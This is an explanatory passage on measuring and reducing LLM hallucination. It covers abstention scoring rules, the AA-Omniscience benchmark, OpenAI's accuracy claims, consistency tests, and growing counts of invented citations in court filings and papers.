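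Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive only when *p* > *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*). The table applies this threshold to a model that is 60% sure.

| Penalty *L* | Answer only above | Expected score if 60% sure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
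| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

Offering partial credit for abstaining creates the same incentive. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns nothing, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their prompts because they found it easier to understand.

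Their experiment tested whether open rubrics would make developers more willing to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. They gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four models. Each model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it kept the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The arrows in the table show the effect of this double check. The error rates are the accuracy minus the published score at *L* = 1.

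| Model | Accuracy, no rubric | Error rate, no rubric | Score at *L* = 1, open rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The double check removed about two thirds of GPT-5's errors, yet it lowered every model's accuracy score. Under the open rubric, it raised every model's score. Most of the remaining errors were ones that a model had made twice, which semantic entropy also fails to catch.

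Stating the penalty also changed behaviour without the double check. At *L* = 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the prompt did not mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. But the models were still not nearly cautious enough. At *L* = 3 and *L* = 9, all four scored below zero without the double check, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score at *L* = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, while under the rubric an answer was worth giving only if its chance of being right was above 75%.

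Much of the benefit comes from the penalty itself, whether or not the model knows about it. With a hidden penalty of *L* = 1, the double check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28, almost as high as the 0.30 it reached under the open rubric. An open rubric matters more at *L* = 0, because it lets a generally cautious model guess when a test asks it to. For that case, though, Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, and GPT-5's score rose only from 0.50 to 0.51.

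Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that, outside tests, people rarely say how sure they want a model to be before it answers. A model could respond well to penalties stated in a test and still guess too often in ordinary conversation. Developers could set a default confidence threshold, but they would have to decide how much worse an error is than an abstention. In the published guidelines for its models, OpenAI ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but gives no numbers.

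Users may also dislike the abstentions. The double check raised the share of SimpleQA questions that GPT-5 left unanswered from about 7% to about 44%. Most everyday questions are easier, so the effect would normally be smaller, but a company that competes for users could still be reluctant to accept it. An answer such as "I would guess 1998" might be more useful than a refusal, but scoring that recognises only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions has no category for hedged answers.

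These methods also add computing costs. The double check requires two answers and a comparison instead of one answer, and semantic entropy, as Farquhar and colleagues used it, requires generating ten extra answers and grouping them. The four-model experiment cost $2,779, or about 16 cents per question for each model across all the scoring conditions. A calibration reward moves most of the cost to training. Damani and colleagues' model used an average of 249 tokens, the small pieces in which models write text, when it analysed its uncertainty at length, compared with 92 for the ordinarily trained model. When they told it to skip the analysis and just state its confidence, it used 113, but its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

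## How often models still err in 2026, and how it is measured

Published error rates for similar models range from a few per cent to more than half, in large part because the tests differ. Test makers often choose questions that models tend to get wrong, which makes error rates higher than in everyday use. Web access also affects error rates greatly, as it did for GPT-5 on SimpleQA.

Test makers also divide the wrong answers by different totals. Suppose two invented models each face the same 100 questions:

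| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 95 |
| Wrong | 10 | 5 |
| Declined | 30 | 0 |
| Error rate (wrong ÷ all questions) | 10% | 5% |
| Wrong ÷ answers given | 14% | 5% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong ÷ all questions not answered correctly) | 25% | 100% |

Model B made half as many errors as Model A, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it guessed on all five of the questions it couldn't answer, while Model A abstained on 30 of its 40. The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the right answer, so someone who wants to know how often a model will tell them something false needs the error rate.

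### AA-Omniscience

The hallucination rate in the last row comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It tests what models know without looking anything up. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), describes 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. An AI agent writes the questions from reliable sources, and people review them. Jackson, Keating and colleagues write in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that this makes it quick to add new topics and update old ones.

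The main result is a net score, scaled to run from −100 to 100. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and an abstention earns 0. This is the same as a penalty of *L* = 1 in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. Model A would score 50 and Model B 90, the reverse of their ranking by hallucination rate.

Only three models scored above zero when the benchmark launched on November 16, 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon became the fourth, out of 40 models, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported. It scored 13, well ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 at 4.8. The other 36 models gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. By April 2026 the best score was 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, with 57% of its answers right, but it scored only 20. Because the score is the percentage of questions answered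 right minus the percentage answered wrong, GPT-5.5 got about 37% wrong and declined to answer only about 6%.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed "saturated" questions, which had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* warns that most models score lower on the new set because the questions changed, not because the models got worse, so old and new scores are not directly comparable. Still, Gemini 4 Carbon led on the harder set at the start of November with a net score of 54, so the improvement since April is very probably real.

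Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but came third on net score, with 46. Its error rate was therefore 68 − 46 = 22%. Carbon's accuracy and error rate can be estimated from its published net score and hallucination rate. If *a* is the share of right answers and *e* the share of wrong ones, the net score gives *a* − *e* = 0.54 and the hallucination rate of 11% gives *e* = 0.11 × (1 − *a*), so *a* ≈ 0.59 and *e* ≈ 0.05.

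| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% |

Fable 5.1 appears to answer more questions correctly, but Carbon is far better at declining to answer when it would otherwise be wrong. On these estimates, Fable 5.1 is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and Carbon is better otherwise. Carbon is therefore clearly preferable for legal or medical questions, where a wrong answer can do serious harm.

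Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate among the listed models, at 4%. But it was not among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have a hallucination rate of 0%, so the rate means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

Developers can train their models on the questions in public benchmarks. Artificial Analysis publishes 10% of its questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points, so there is little sign that training on the public questions has inflated the results.

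Artificial Analysis also included AA-Omniscience in the January 2026 version of its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted overall ranking, though it has since replaced that version. Including it was close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, since a leading ranking that penalizes errors gives developers a reason to reduce them.

### OpenAI's claims after GPT-4

OpenAI has made several accuracy claims since its 40% figure of 2023, and it has kept changing the test. In August 2025, *Introducing GPT-5* reported results on prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic, with web search on. GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than those of GPT-4o, the previous model for most ChatGPT users. With reasoning on, they were about 80% less likely to contain one than those of o3, an earlier reasoning model.

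The GPT-5 system card reports errors in two ways. Compared with GPT-4o, the share of claims that contained an error fell by 26%, while the share of responses with at least one major error fell by 44%. The size of the reported improvement therefore depends on which measure is used.

In March 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and that its whole responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. The two reductions can differ because a response may contain several false claims. If ten responses contain three false claims each, correcting one in each response removes a third of the false claims, but all ten responses still contain an error.

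The GPT-5.4 test used prompts on which users had flagged factual errors, so it may overstate the newer model's improvement for the same reason as the 2023 test.

Multiplying these percentages together would not give a meaningful figure for the total improvement since 2023, because they measure different things. The 2023 figure was a rise in accuracy on adversarial questions, the GPT-5 figure was a fall in faulty responses to ordinary prompts with web search, and the GPT-5.4 figure was a fall in false claims on flagged prompts. The comparisons also leave gaps between models, because GPT-5 was compared with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4, and GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5. Relative reductions also don't show how often a model still errs, since a 45% reduction could take an error rate from 20% to 11% or from 2% to 1.1%.

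GPT-5.5, which is newer than any of these models, still gave wrong answers to more than a third of the questions on AA-Omniscience. OpenAI's claims could still be true of ordinary ChatGPT use, because the questions on AA-Omniscience are much harder and models can't search for the answers.

### Asking the same question again

A single score also doesn't show whether a model gives the same answer each time. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff marked repeated answers to 22 of these questions by hand, using criteria including accuracy, timeliness and consistency. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

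Many answers were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. The failures tended to be less obvious. Chatbots sometimes presented an old figure or policy as current. Several presented rules that apply in only one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, which could mislead someone in Scotland about what they are entitled to. A few answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model's answer became incoherent.

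Twenty-two questions are too few to give an error rate for chatbots in general. But a benchmark with short, fixed answers would miss most of these problems. For example, "You need photo ID to vote" is right for some elections and wrong for others, and the answer can change when Parliament passes a law.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, measured consistency on a larger scale, testing 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy. In one, the model must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the strictest score counts a family only if the model succeeds consistently across the variants and when asked again.

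The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but their strict scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small error rates add up over repeated attempts, so a model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, has only an 89% chance of being right four times in a row. Some of the smaller and faster models did far worse, with strict scores as low as 18.6%, although they too could solve nearly every family at least some of the time.

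*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Even Astra made at least one error in about one in 13 families.

These numbers are limited evidence about hallucination. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, such as miscounting mugs, which is a different failure from inventing a birthday. Kelly and colleagues also kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The prompts are easy for people but were selected to be hard for models, so we can infer little from the scores about easy questions in general. The selection may also have slightly favored OpenAI, because four of the five models came from Google and Anthropic, and newer models from the same companies may share their weaknesses.

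### Invented references in tests and in court

The clearest improvement has been in invented references, once the best-known kind of hallucination. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented a citation. In a blog post with the same title, Turner (2026) read their chart as showing the best current models "at or approaching zero".

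The citation test was part of a study in which Queen and Zou of Stanford University checked 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They called a finding "expired" if the trend across models had reduced the effect to a fifth of its original size or less. By that rule, 44% of the findings had expired, including the one on citations. An expired finding can still hold for some models, and some of those tested still invented references. The findings on hallucinations in niche subjects and on invented software package names had weakened but not expired.

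Real references that don't support the claims attached to them, the main problem in HalluHard, may now be the larger risk.

Courts keep finding more invented references in filings. The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which the court found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material, usually a fake citation. With a few exceptions, it leaves out mere accusations. Because the database counts decisions, the number of filings with invented citations must be higher.

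| Date | Decisions in the database |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 149 |
| December 2025 | 690 |
| April 2026 | 1,352 |
| October 2026 | 2,184 |

The April figure comes from Charlotin's page, and the two 2025 figures come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The company Vaquill AI took the latest count from the database, with 1,492 of the cases in the United States. The database grew by almost three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and by about five a day after that. A separate British list, which also includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October 2026, according to Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

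In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers from four large online collections. They found a sharp rise in references to works that don't exist, and estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 of them.

This is consistent with the Stanford result. Delay partly explains the difference, since a 2026 court decision may concern a document someone drafted in 2025 with a model that was already old. People also keep using older, smaller or free models after better ones come out. In addition, the Stanford prompts asked for short literature reviews, whereas a lawyer's request for a case that supports a weak argument may be more likely to lead a model to invent one.

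Heavier use can also increase the number of invented references, even if models improve. If the newest models invented references a tenth as often as their predecessors but people used them for twenty times as many documents, the number would double. The database counts the cases courts caught but not the filings that lawyers and other litigants prepared with AI, so it can't show whether the rate per filing is rising or falling.

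Better detection probably adds to the count, though people disagree about how much. eDiscovery Today doubted that it explained the rise in 2025, because it should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. That is a reasonable point, but courts seldom recheck citations in old filings. If a judge missed an invented citation in 2023, the database has no decision to include.
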